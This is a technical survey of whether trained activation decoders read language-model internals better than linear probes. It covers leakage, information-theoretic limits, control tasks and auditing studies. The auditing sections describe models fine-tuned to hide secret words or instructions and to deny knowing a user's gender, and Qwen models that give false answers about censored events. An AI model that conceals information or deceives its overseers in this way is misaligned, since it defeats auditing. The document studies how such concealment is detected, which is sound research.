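One test in *LatentQA* takes activations from a phrase that mentions a person or thing and asks a factual question about it, such as which sport LeBron James plays. If the activations identify LeBron James but no direction in them separates basketball players from footballers, a linear probe trained on 80 other athletes has no basis for predicting his sport. A decoder that recovers his name can still answer "basketball" using facts stored in its own weights.

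The decoder can give this correct answer without having seen any test item, but the answer shows only that the activations identify the person. The decoder would give the same answer even if the target model never computed his sport while reading the phrase. A decoder can exploit activations in this way whenever they reveal enough of the text, so a score that fairly measures what someone can recover may still be a poor measure of what the target model represents.

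### What an honest decoder can't add

All four advantages help a decoder extract an answer or work one out, but they don't let it get more information about the label than the activations contain. We can state this limit precisely using mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A.

Let Y be the label of a test item, h all the activations that the decoder receives, and θ the decoder's parameters, and keep the question fixed. The decoder computes its output from h and θ alone. Computation can't create information about Y, a result known as the data-processing inequality, so the output carries no more information about Y than h and θ do together. The chain rule for mutual information then splits that total in two:

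I(Y; output) ≤ I(Y; h, θ) = I(Y; h) + I(Y; θ | h)

The last term is the information the parameters add about the label once the activations are known. If the decoder's training was independent of the test pair (h, Y), this term is zero, and the decoder's output can contain no more information about the label than the activations do. This also holds if the decoder samples its answer, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the label.

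The term isn't zero when, for example, the decoder has memorised some of the evaluation labels. Suppose a researcher labels 100 prompts by tossing a coin for each. The activations contain no information about the tosses, so a decoder that hasn't seen the labels will be right about 50% of the time, however many layers it has and whatever else it learned in training. If 60 of the prompts and their labels were in the decoder's training data and it memorised them, it will get those 60 right and about half of the other 40, for an accuracy of about 80%. For each memorised prompt, the decoder's parameters supply the one bit of label information that the activations lack.

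A decoder that knows LeBron James plays basketball can use that fact without exceeding the limit. Each athlete's sport is fixed, and only the athlete varies between test items, so activations that identify the athlete also determine the label. The decoder uses its knowledge to convert the name into the sport.

This also means that a decoder can satisfy the inequality despite leakage. If the activations fully determine the label, the parameters have no uncertainty left to remove, so the last term is zero even for a decoder that has memorised the test answers. Leakage still raises that decoder's score, because the decoder can recall answers that it would otherwise have to work out. This situation is common. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proved that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any grammatical label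 as the original sentence, assuming only that different contexts never produce identical vectors.

### Usable information

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an intercepted coded message. In principle, the coded text has as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation would break the code, but the message is useless to a reader who can't break it.

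They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss, −log f(Y | X), that any predictor f in the family can achieve when it receives X. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X. The usable information is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In the XOR example, half the reviews are favourable, so the loss without the activations is 1 bit. The best logistic regression gives every review a probability of 0.5, so its loss is also 1 bit and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. The network with two hidden units can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its output, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. More generally, the 2026 paper *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*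 notes that a label encoded in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information and low usable information.

Processing can increase usable information, but not mutual information. Adding the product x₁x₂ to the activations raises the information a linear probe can use from 0 to 1 bit. Each layer of a target model may similarly make a label easier to read without adding information that wasn't in the text.

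A linear probe estimates how much information a weighted sum of the activations can extract. A trained decoder is a single predictor from a much richer family, so its score on new items gives a lower bound on how much that family can extract. Because these are different quantities, the decoder can score higher without either measurement being wrong.

Richer families are harder to measure reliably. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the usable information in N sampled examples and its true value:

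difference ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

This holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. B is a limit on how large a log-probability can be, and R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. When R is large, the sample estimate of usable information can be too high, but a family that is too simple will miss real relationships.

### The dispute over powerful probes

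Years before trained decoders appeared, researchers disagreed about whether a powerful probe reveals what a representation contains or simply learns the task. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, which use random labels, to help answer this question. In their part-of-speech control, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so if "dog" drew the verb tag, every occurrence of "dog" was labeled a verb. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

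| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe predicted random tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably help. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

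Pimentel and colleagues replied that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, because a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the representation, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They saw no difference between learning the task and finding the information. They also saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since much of knowing a language is remembering words.

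Their argument holds if the question is whether the information is present. But they also proved that the vectors contain everything the sentence does, which makes the answer to that question trivial. They accepted that researchers may actually care about how easily the information can be extracted, and left measuring that to others.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes a simpler representation as the baseline, instead of random labels. Its tests on eleven languages compared BERT's vectors with word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be negative. The paper attributes this to finite training data, so even with this baseline the score depended on how well the probe could learn.

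Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction. They split a probe's expected loss into parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here T is the label, R the representation, p the true distribution of labels given R, and q the probe's prediction. The KL term measures how far q is from p, so a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. They also showed that random labels and simplified representations lead to nearly the same errors if the randomisation is perfect.

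Zhu and Rudzicz claim more support for this equivalence than their experiments provide. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated with each other about as weakly.

Control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, are harder to interpret when the readout is itself a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained labels by prompting a language model instead of fitting a separate classifier. The prompted model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Measured by this gap, called selectivity, prompting was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Probing via Prompting*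 therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents high selectivity as evidence that a representation encodes a property. The controls work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching a state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeded more often at early positions than at late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and refitted the probes. All 50 probes in its main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

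Nadaf found six false positives with a similar control. On the task of naming an object's usual colour, nonlinear probes ranked the correct answer in their top ten for 82% to 88% of held-out examples across all six models. Probes trained on shuffled colours did so for 88% to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could list nearly all of them without using the activations.

Selectivity isn't a valid measure for a trained decoder that stays fixed, because measuring selectivity requires training the readout on random labels. A fixed decoder would score at chance on newly randomised labels and appear perfectly selective, even if it had memorised every real label in the test set.

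## Have trained decoders beaten linear probes in published tests?

Trained decoders have scored higher than linear probes in published tests, but the best-known margin, an average of 32.2 percentage points in *LatentQA*, comes from a comparison in which the decoder and the probe read different language models. When researchers later trained activation oracles on the same tasks as linear probes, the oracles matched the probes but never significantly exceeded them. Several other prominent decoder results come from tests that did not include a linear probe.

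### Factual questions and the copied probe scores

For its factual questions, *LatentQA* gave the decoder activations from a phrase that mentions the subject and let it generate up to 20 tokens in reply. The table compares the decoder's accuracy with that of a linear probe and of the untrained method in *Patchscopes* (2024).

| Question (accuracy, %) | Trained decoder on Llama-3-8B | Linear probe on GPT-J | Patchscopes on Llama-3-8B | Patchscopes on GPT-J |
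|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 86.9 | 17.7 | 24.3 | 51.0 |
| Food and country | 68.9 | 5.1 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| Athlete and position | 65.2 | 75.9 | 51.0 | 72.2 |
| Athlete and sport | 90.4 | 53.8 | 28.9 | 46.3 |
| Product and company | 71.5 | 58.9 | 28.0 | 63.2 |
| Star and constellation | 39.2 | 17.5 | 24.6 | 18.4 |
| Average | 70.4 | 38.2 | 32.2 | 52.5 |

The decoder scored higher than the probe on every question except athletes' positions. But the first version of *LatentQA*, from December 2024, took its probe scores from *Patchscopes*, which had fitted the probes to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives the same source and the same six scores. It includes new Patchscopes runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but no new probe.

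The layers and inputs also differ. The decoder's scores are averaged over the first 15 layers of Llama, while the probe's are averaged over all the layers of GPT-J. The decoder received activations from the whole phrase, but the probe received only the one from the subject's last token. The GPT-J tests used only facts that GPT-J could produce within 20 tokens, and the same filter would keep a different set of facts for Llama. The error margins also mean different things, since *Patchscopes* reports the "± 2.2" beside the probe's 17.7% as a standard deviation, but *LatentQA* labels it a 99% confidence interval.

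The two Patchscopes columns suggest how much such differences can matter, since the same method averaged 52.5% on GPT-J and 32.2% on Llama. A change of that size in the probe's average, about 20 points, would either shrink the decoder's lead to about 12 points or widen it to about 52. Part of the drop in the Patchscopes average may come from the scoring rule. On GPT-J, an answer counted as correct if patching into any layer of the receiving model produced it, so Patchscopes had many chances at each question and the probe had only one.

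The probe was also at a disadvantage on GPT-J itself. Like Nadaf's probes, it could not learn answers that were missing from its training data, and six of the twelve tasks in *Patchscopes* had fewer than 40 examples, which the researchers divided into three folds. The scores fit this explanation, since the probe did best on athletes' positions, which many athletes share. Without any training, the patching method scored significantly higher than the probe on six of the twelve tasks and significantly lower on one.

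The decoder's scores show that, without labelled examples of the task, it can answer questions with many possible answers, but they don't show how it would compare with a probe fitted to Llama's activations on a task with enough examples of each answer.

*LatentQA* also tested whether the decoder could identify a persona that a hidden instruction had given the target model. The paper included no probe baseline for this test, arguing that a probe would need to know the possible personas in advance. However, the test's final step gave GPT-4o a list of 25 personas and asked it to choose the one that best matched the decoder's answers, so a researcher could have fitted a 25-way probe to other dialogues with the same personas.

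### Auditing tests without a probe

The main tests of Karvonen and colleagues asked whether an oracle could uncover something that a fine-tuned target model was hiding. Three of them involved secrets:

- In Taboo, each of 20 models gave clues to a secret word without saying it.
- In User Gender, the model tailored its answers to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender.
- In Secret Side Constraint, the model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it.

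A fourth test asked what kind of harmful advice a model had learned to give, such as risky financial advice.

For the three secrets, the baselines were the best results from an earlier study, whose tools included the logit lens, steering, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into learned features. On Taboo, the oracle scored 21% and the best of these interpretability methods scored 4%. On Secret Side Constraint, the scores were 59% and 52%. On two of the three tasks, the oracle matched or exceeded the best black-box method, which used only the target model's text. For the harmful-advice test, the baseline combined Patchscopes with steering.

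None of these methods is a linear probe trained on labelled examples, so the results don't show whether an oracle reads activations better than a probe does. To identify one of 20 secret words, a probe would need labelled activations from models hiding each word. An auditor facing an unknown model wouldn't have those, but an oracle can attempt the task without them. User Gender has only two answers, so a researcher could train a probe on other conversations in which the user's gender is known and apply it to the fine-tuned model. That would be a useful baseline, although the probe might not transfer.

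### Sycophancy, accuracy and AUROC

An early test of activation oracles included a probe and concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. The researchers chose questions on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer when the prompt hinted at the user's preference. They then asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer, using ten prompts with a hint and ten without.

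Given activations from the model's whole response, the oracle reached an AUROC of 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data and warned that the figure was probably too high. The test also used only 20 prompts. If each counts as one independent example, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.60 is about 0.13, so the oracle's result is compatible with both chance and the probe's score.

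Bauer and colleagues later examined why oracles seemed to perform near chance on such tasks. Oracles based on Qwen models often output "no" whatever the question, but they may give "yes" a higher score for some inputs than for others. On a related sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83.

Accuracy tends to favour the probe in such comparisons. Fitting a logistic regression sets its bias term, and so its cut-off, using labelled examples from the task, while the oracle keeps whatever tendency towards one answer it acquired in earlier training. AUROC removes this difference because, as the earlier film-review example showed, a badly placed cut-off lowers accuracy but not AUROC.

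This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUROC. A general tendency to answer "no" can't lower an AUROC calculated from graded scores, but it could lower one calculated from only the final "yes" and "no" answers, because most examples would then be tied. The oracle's score of 0.83 also doesn't show that it beats a probe that scored 0.77, because the two scores come from different sets of examples, and Bauer and colleagues give no probe score for their sycophancy task.

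### Training an oracle on the probe's own task

Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles narrowly on a set of difficult chain-of-thought tasks that Ivanova and colleagues published in March 2026. This is the closest published test to a like-for-like comparison, because these oracles were trained on examples of the task. Bauer and colleagues report in their appendix that the oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly outperformed them. They advise people who build oracles to aim for the performance of probes.

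The result suggests that an oracle's extra layers and general knowledge may add little when a probe has suitable labels. A weighted sum of the activations may be enough to predict the labels, or the oracle may need more examples than the tasks provided to learn anything more complicated. The appendix gives no scores, sample sizes or error bars for this comparison. The result is therefore some evidence against a large advantage for the oracle, but the comparison could have missed an advantage of a few points.

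### Oracles that fail to report a familiar secret

Training an oracle on a particular model can also make it worse at reading that model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: book, flag, leaf, moon or wave. For each word, two copies learned to give helpful clues and two learned to refuse attempts to extract it. One copy in each pair was trained only on data from the guessing game, and the other on data that was half ordinary conversation.

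The researchers trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and others on activations from the fine-tuned copies. All the oracles used the same texts and questions, so only the model supplying the activations differed. For the clue-giving models trained only on the game, the table shows that an oracle trained on a model hiding a word such as "leaf" was especially bad at detecting that word, contrary to what one would expect.

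| Oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Word or close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The failure was specific to the word. When a target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on "leaf" models gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. Oracles trained on "moon" models did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse, and they differed less from each other there.

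One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore a trace of the hidden word because the trace was present throughout its training activations but never helped it answer a training question. If so, prior exposure to a target model doesn't always inflate a decoder's score.

The study's linear probes used the average activations of each response to classify it as one of the five words or the original model, so chance was 16.7%. Mean accuracy was above 98% in every condition and at every layer tested. This accuracy isn't directly comparable with the oracle's 35%, because the probe had labelled examples and six options, while the oracle had to name the word without a list of options.

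The probes may also have learned to identify each of the 20 fine-tuned models from features specific to that model, and to match it to its word, without detecting the word itself. This was possible because the researchers didn't group the folds by model, so responses from the same model appeared in both training and test data. Even on unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic questions, accuracy was between 98.3% and 99.7%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* acknowledges that its main probe results don't establish that a probe could detect the word in a new model.

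A further test partly addresses this problem. The researchers trained probes on responses from models fine-tuned with one method and tested them on responses from models fine-tuned with another, so the probes hadn't seen the test models. They report that the probes transferred across many conditions. But models hiding the same word also shared much of their fine-tuning data, which could have left a common trace besides the word itself.

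The researchers also fitted probes to activations inside the oracles. When the target model was giving hints, probes at layer 33 identified its hidden word with about 93% accuracy, even in oracles that often failed to name the word. The researchers conclude that the oracle still represents the word but suppresses it when answering.

This evidence is hard to interpret because the probes averaged activations over the oracle's own answer, including its guess at the word. If an oracle regularly answers "tree" for models hiding "leaf", a probe can identify those models from "tree" alone. According to the study's appendix, the target's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, yet probes at layer 4 were already about 98% accurate. At layer 4, the answer's activations can depend only on the prompt and the words already written, so those probes must have used those words. The layer-33 probes could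 have used them too.

Removing the fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle raised the probability of the hidden word, which is stronger evidence that training had changed how the oracle reports it. The drop from 94% to 35% doesn't depend on any of the probes, but it may depend on the training method. Karvonen and colleagues add activations after the second layer and adjust their length, whereas this study added them unadjusted at layer 18.

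### Giving both readouts the same input

Bauer and colleagues tested how much a decoder gains from reading different or additional layers. Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 raised an oracle's score on AObench by 0.025, and they report a gain of 0.05 with five neighbouring layers. The largest improvement was on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. Longer inputs can slow training, however, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that a single layer about 65% of the way through the model gives most of the benefit.

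The number of tokens whose activations a decoder receives can also affect its score. On a task of explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens.

The AObench results compare oracles with one another, so they don't show whether a probe would benefit as much from more layers. A researcher could test this by training a probe on the five activations joined into one vector. For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, a yes/no probe would have 20,480 weights and a bias. It would still be linear but would need enough labelled examples to fit the extra weights.

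A decoder also receives the question, while an ordinary probe uses activations that the target model computed without it. Prompted probing reduces this difference. The researcher adds a task prompt after the text, such as "Is this review sarcastic?", runs the target model on both, and fits a new linear probe to the activations after the prompt. The target model's nonlinear layers can then process the question before the probe is applied. In the earlier example where a review's sentiment depended on both warmth and sincerity, the target model might combine the two into a form that a linear probe can use.

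This makes prompted probing a useful baseline when the goal is to predict a label as accurately as possible. It is less suitable for finding out what the target model represents without the prompt, because the prompt changes the activations, and a high score may reflect an answer the model computed only because it was prompted.

### The published comparisons

The table includes tests without a probe, because readers could otherwise mistake their results for evidence that decoders outperform probes.

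| Test | Result | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|
| Six factual questions in *LatentQA* | Decoder higher on five, probe on one; averages 70.4% and 38.2% | No. The probe scores came from another model, with different layers and inputs. |
| Twelve tasks in *Patchscopes* | Untrained decoder significantly higher on six, probe on one | Partly. Both used GPT-J, but the decoder had more attempts and the probe had few examples. |
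| Hidden personas in *LatentQA* | No probe result | No probe tested. |
| Four auditing tasks of Karvonen and colleagues | Oracle matched or exceeded the other interpretability methods | No probe among the named baselines. |
| Early sycophancy test on Qwen3-32B | Probe higher; AUROC 0.77 against 0.60 | No. The probe's score came from its training data, and the test used only 20 prompts. |
| Later sycophancy task of Bauer and colleagues | Oracle accuracy 0.50, AUROC 0.83 | No probe score reported. |
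| Chain-of-thought tasks of Bauer and colleagues | No significant advantage for the oracle | Closest to it, but without published scores. |
| Hidden words in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* | Probe above 98%; oracle trained on the same word 35% | No. The probe chose from six labels, and its folds mixed responses from the same models. |

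## Is the decoder reading the activations, or inferring the answer from text and its own knowledge?

A decoder's correct answer may reveal little about the target model even without train/evaluation leakage. For example, if a decoder correctly classifies a film review written after the decoder's training ended, it can't have learned the review or its label in training. But it may have used text inversion, recovering the review's words from the activations and then classifying them itself. It may also have relied on facts stored in its own weights, as in the earlier example of LeBron James's sport. Keeping training and evaluation data completely separate prevents neither, because a decoder can do both with items it wasn't trained on.

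A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the target model had computed the label, or that the decoder found anything an auditor couldn't have found by reading the text.

These explanations are hard to rule out because a model with fixed weights normally computes its activations from its input text alone. The activations can provide information that a reader couldn't get from the visible text in three situations: the target model's weights contain facts that the reader doesn't know, the target has processed earlier text that the reader hasn't seen, or a researcher has altered the activations during the run. The most informative tests deliberately create one of these situations.

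### How far text alone goes

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the six factual tests from *LatentQA* and added a text-only baseline. This was an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct given the original text and the question, but no activations. It averaged 64%, the same as the trained decoder. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the text-only model averaged 68% and the decoder 61%. The Llama decoder did better on some questions, such as athletes' sports (84% against 76%), but the 20-token limit on answers penalises an ordinary chat model for wordy replies.

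They then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for a decoder to work this way. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a passage from its layer-15 activations. Its reconstructions of the texts from the factual tests, which it hadn't trained on, scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. An ordinary Llama given only these reconstructions averaged about 64% again.

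Inversion works much less well from a single activation, with a best BLEU score of 13. From one activation of a text ending "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", the inverter produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which has the right topic and date but the wrong name. Limiting a decoder to one activation therefore makes text inversion harder but doesn't prevent it.

The *LatentQA* decoder could have achieved its score by recovering the text, although this evidence doesn't prove that it did. The six factual tests therefore can't show that it learned anything from the activations beyond the text.

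### PersonaQA

To separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and fine-tuned target models on biographies of them and interviews about them. Each persona had a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. At test time, the target model received only "My name is" followed by the persona's name, and the decoder had to supply an attribute. Text inversion can recover the name in the prompt, but not the attribute.

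The test has three versions. In the original, each persona's attributes fit the stereotype its name suggests. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes among the personas, and the fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes, with Llama as both target and decoder.

| Version | Example | Text-only model | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
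|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz: Pakistan, cricket | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz: France, skiing | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna: Veloria, Zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did best when a stereotype gave the right answer, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the answer could come only from the target model's new knowledge. Patchscopes seems to do better on the shuffled version, but it again had many attempts at each question. When Li and colleagues gave the text-only model as many attempts, its average rose from 1% to 8%, so much of the Patchscopes score probably comes from repeated guesses at common answers.

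They also scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled personas against the original, stereotyped attributes. The answers matched those attributes 40% of the time on average, and 94% of the time for countries. For example, the model had learned that Mohammad Aziz is from France, but the decoder reading its activations typically gave the country that the name suggests.

Li and colleagues conclude that decoders often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. That is a likely explanation for why the decoder missed what the target had been taught. But the target began as the same Llama model, and fine-tuning may not have erased its association between the name and Pakistan, so the decoder could have read that older association from the activations.

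The fantasy version is also hard because the decoder must produce words it has never encountered, such as "Zephyrball". Li and colleagues therefore built a larger set of 200 fantasy personas, with at most ten possible values per attribute, and first taught the decoder's base model about some of them. In the paper's original version, the decoder still scored zero.

Linear probes averaged 25% on this larger set, where random guessing would give about 10%. Each probe received one activation, from the last token of the name, with 160 personas used for training and the other 40 for testing. The target model had learned about all 200, so a probe could succeed on a test persona only if the target encoded attributes such as favourite sport similarly across personas, or if the names themselves gave hints. With 40 test personas, the standard error for a single attribute is about 7 percentage points,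 but an average over six attributes is less noisy. The solver ran for only five iterations, so better-fitted probes might have scored higher.

The probes' result suggests that the activations held some information that the decoder failed to report. But a probe chose from ten known labels, while the decoder had to write the answer unaided. In the paper's ICML 2026 version, a decoder whose base model had learned persona data performed about as well as the probes. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that a decoder's success on PersonaQA depends heavily on what it has already learned, rather than the claim that probes beat decoders.

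### The reply from the activation-oracle researchers

Karvonen and colleagues addressed this challenge using oracles trained on their wider mixture of data. The original PersonaQA dataset wasn't public, so they built a shuffled version with 100 personas. On the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no decoder training to about 14% with the full mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but narrower training mixtures did about as well as the full one on that model.

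An attribute value often belonged to only three to five of the 100 personas, which implies roughly 20 to 33 values per attribute, so uniform guessing would be right 3–5% of the time. The oracle's 14% is clearly higher, but it may also have learned during training to give short, plausible answers, which would raise its score without reading the activations. Scoring the answers for one persona against the attributes of another would measure this effect.

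The same scarcity ruled out a linear probe. Karvonen and colleagues cite the 25% from the earlier study for context, but it isn't a ceiling for their oracles, because it comes from another model and dataset and from a choice among ten labels.

They also doubt that the activations contained the facts. Their fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the personas correctly but were near chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. If the target model can't use a fact when someone rephrases the question, the activations at the persona's name may not encode it well.

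### Identical words with different histories

In 2026, the researchers behind the 20-prompt sycophancy test described earlier tested the oracle for Qwen3-32B further, this time for text inversion. One test used pairs of math problems, one complete and the other missing a necessary fact. For example, one prompt gave a swimming pool's length and width, and its partner gave only the floor area. The target model's responses to both sometimes contained the same neutral phrase, such as "No, because it's a". The researchers gave the oracle the activations from these phrases and asked whether the problem was missing information.

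The oracle gave the same classification to both members of the pair in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time for complete problems. An oracle sensitive to the target model's state should have distinguished the two members of each pair if that state differed at those tokens. It may not have differed, because the target may not represent that a fact is missing while writing "No, because it's a". A linear probe fitted to the same phrases would have been a useful check. Comparing only final classifications also misses smaller shifts in the oracle's confidence.

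In a second test, the team took cases in which the oracle had correctly explained why the target model was about to revise its reasoning, then changed an earlier step so that the target would revise for a different reason. The tokens given to the oracle stayed the same. In one case, the target was verifying that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation changed accordingly, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it was reading. Across 15 edited transcripts, whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

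The oracle didn't receive the surrounding text, so it must have read these keywords from the activations. But it was probably reading nearby wording, which an auditor could see anyway.

A third test shows that a decoder can reveal hidden facts from its own knowledge, without reading activations. Qwen3 models have learned facts about subjects censored in China, but they often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The researchers gave the oracle activations from prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square killings and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked what the model was hiding. The oracle revealed censored facts, but did so more readily when it received no activations. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts, and its fine-tuning apparently made it less likely to withhold them. An ordinary Qwen model that read the transcript did about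 as well as the oracle, and sometimes better. Three prompts are too few to show that the oracle ignores activations, but the test does show that a correct answer about censored facts isn't evidence that the oracle used the activations.

### Evidence that decoders read more than the text

The same team found a case that text inversion can't easily explain. They steered the target model by adding a vector for "pirate" to its activations at increasing strengths, then asked the oracle whether the model was behaving strangely and what it was thinking about. At a strength of 0.15, the output was nearly identical to the unsteered text. A language model that read only the output detected no change, but the oracle did. At 0.5, the pirate influence was visible in the text itself.

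This is good evidence that an oracle can respond to something in the activations that isn't apparent from the text. It is less clear how far this generalises, because the test used only one concept, and pirates appear in the *LatentQA* data the oracle was trained on. An inserted vector may also be easier to detect than a state that arises naturally.

Tests with hidden facts support the same conclusion. In the Taboo task, the secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an oracle can't find it by reconstructing the text. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle given one activation named the word in 46.6% of cases. When they sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed, 19.4% of the items remained, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. In Karvonen and colleagues' harmful-advice test, the oracle received the difference between the original and fine-tuned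 models' activations on the same prompt. Subtraction removes much of what the prompt contributes to both, yet the oracle could still identify the subject of the fine-tuning.

Results on explaining why a model revises its reasoning are mixed. In the 2026 stress tests, about 10% of the oracle's explanations were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300. Some of these may be luck, since if the oracle and the text-only model both guessed independently, each would be right in some cases where the other was wrong. A fairer count would also include the cases that the text-only model got right and the oracle got wrong. Bauer and colleagues instead compared average scores, and the original oracle with 50 activations scored higher than an ordinary Qwen3-8B with the full text.

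Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked one of their natural language autoencoder's descriptions by intervening on the target model, Claude Opus 4.6, as it completed a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

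The result shows that the reconstructor can turn a description into a direction that affects the target's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about how the verbaliser arrived at "rabbit", because a reader who saw only "carrot" and "grab it" might guess the same, and the mouse direction might have worked whatever the original description said. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that descriptions can contain false claims about the input. For example, the description for a text about a historical dynasty may include a king the text never mentions. Such errors usually fit the theme of the text, which is what we would expect if the verbaliser recovers the gist and fills in the details from its own knowledge.

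### Controls for text and prior knowledge

A text-only control model receives the question and the text that produced the activations. If it matches the decoder, the test can't show that the activations were needed. If the decoder does better, the text-only model may just have been weak, so it should start from the same base model and receive equivalent training. Li and colleagues did this in one experiment by training Llama on the *LatentQA* questions with text in place of activations. The result also depends on how much text the control receives. In the 2026 stress tests, a language model given only the words at the probed tokens correctly explained none of 181 revisions, but it explained 51 when also given the user's prompt. The same control applies to linear probes, since a classifier trained on the words alone may predict the label as well as a probe does.

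Running the decoder with no activations tests whether it can answer from the question and its own knowledge. If it scores 80% with activations and 78% without, the activations have added little. The question alone can strongly influence the answer. When Li and colleagues wrote in the prompt that a currency "must be" the shekel, the decoder's answer agreed, although the activations came from a text about a New Zealand coin. The decoder may also behave oddly without activations because that input is unfamiliar, so a researcher might run it with the average activation as well. This control is trivial for a linear probe because, with h set to zero, the probe's output depends only on its bias. Every item then gets the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5.

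Swapping activations between items tests whether the decoder uses them, while keeping its input realistic. The researcher asks about one persona but supplies activations from another, then scores the answer against both. If the decoder relies on the activations, its answer should match the second persona. If it relies on the question or on common answers, its answer will hardly change. The swap can't rule out text inversion, because the decoder could still recover the second persona's text from the activations and infer the answer from that. A linear probe receives no question and its output depends only on the activations, so for a probe the swap only measures the score to expect by chance.

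The only direct test for text inversion is to compare activations from the same passage when the model's internal state differs. Researchers can change the state by steering the model, fine-tuning it, or changing the text before the passage. If the decoder can tell the two states apart, the words in the passage can't explain its success. But if the earlier text differs, the decoder may have recovered that text, as the "units digit" example suggests, so steering and fine-tuning give cleaner tests.

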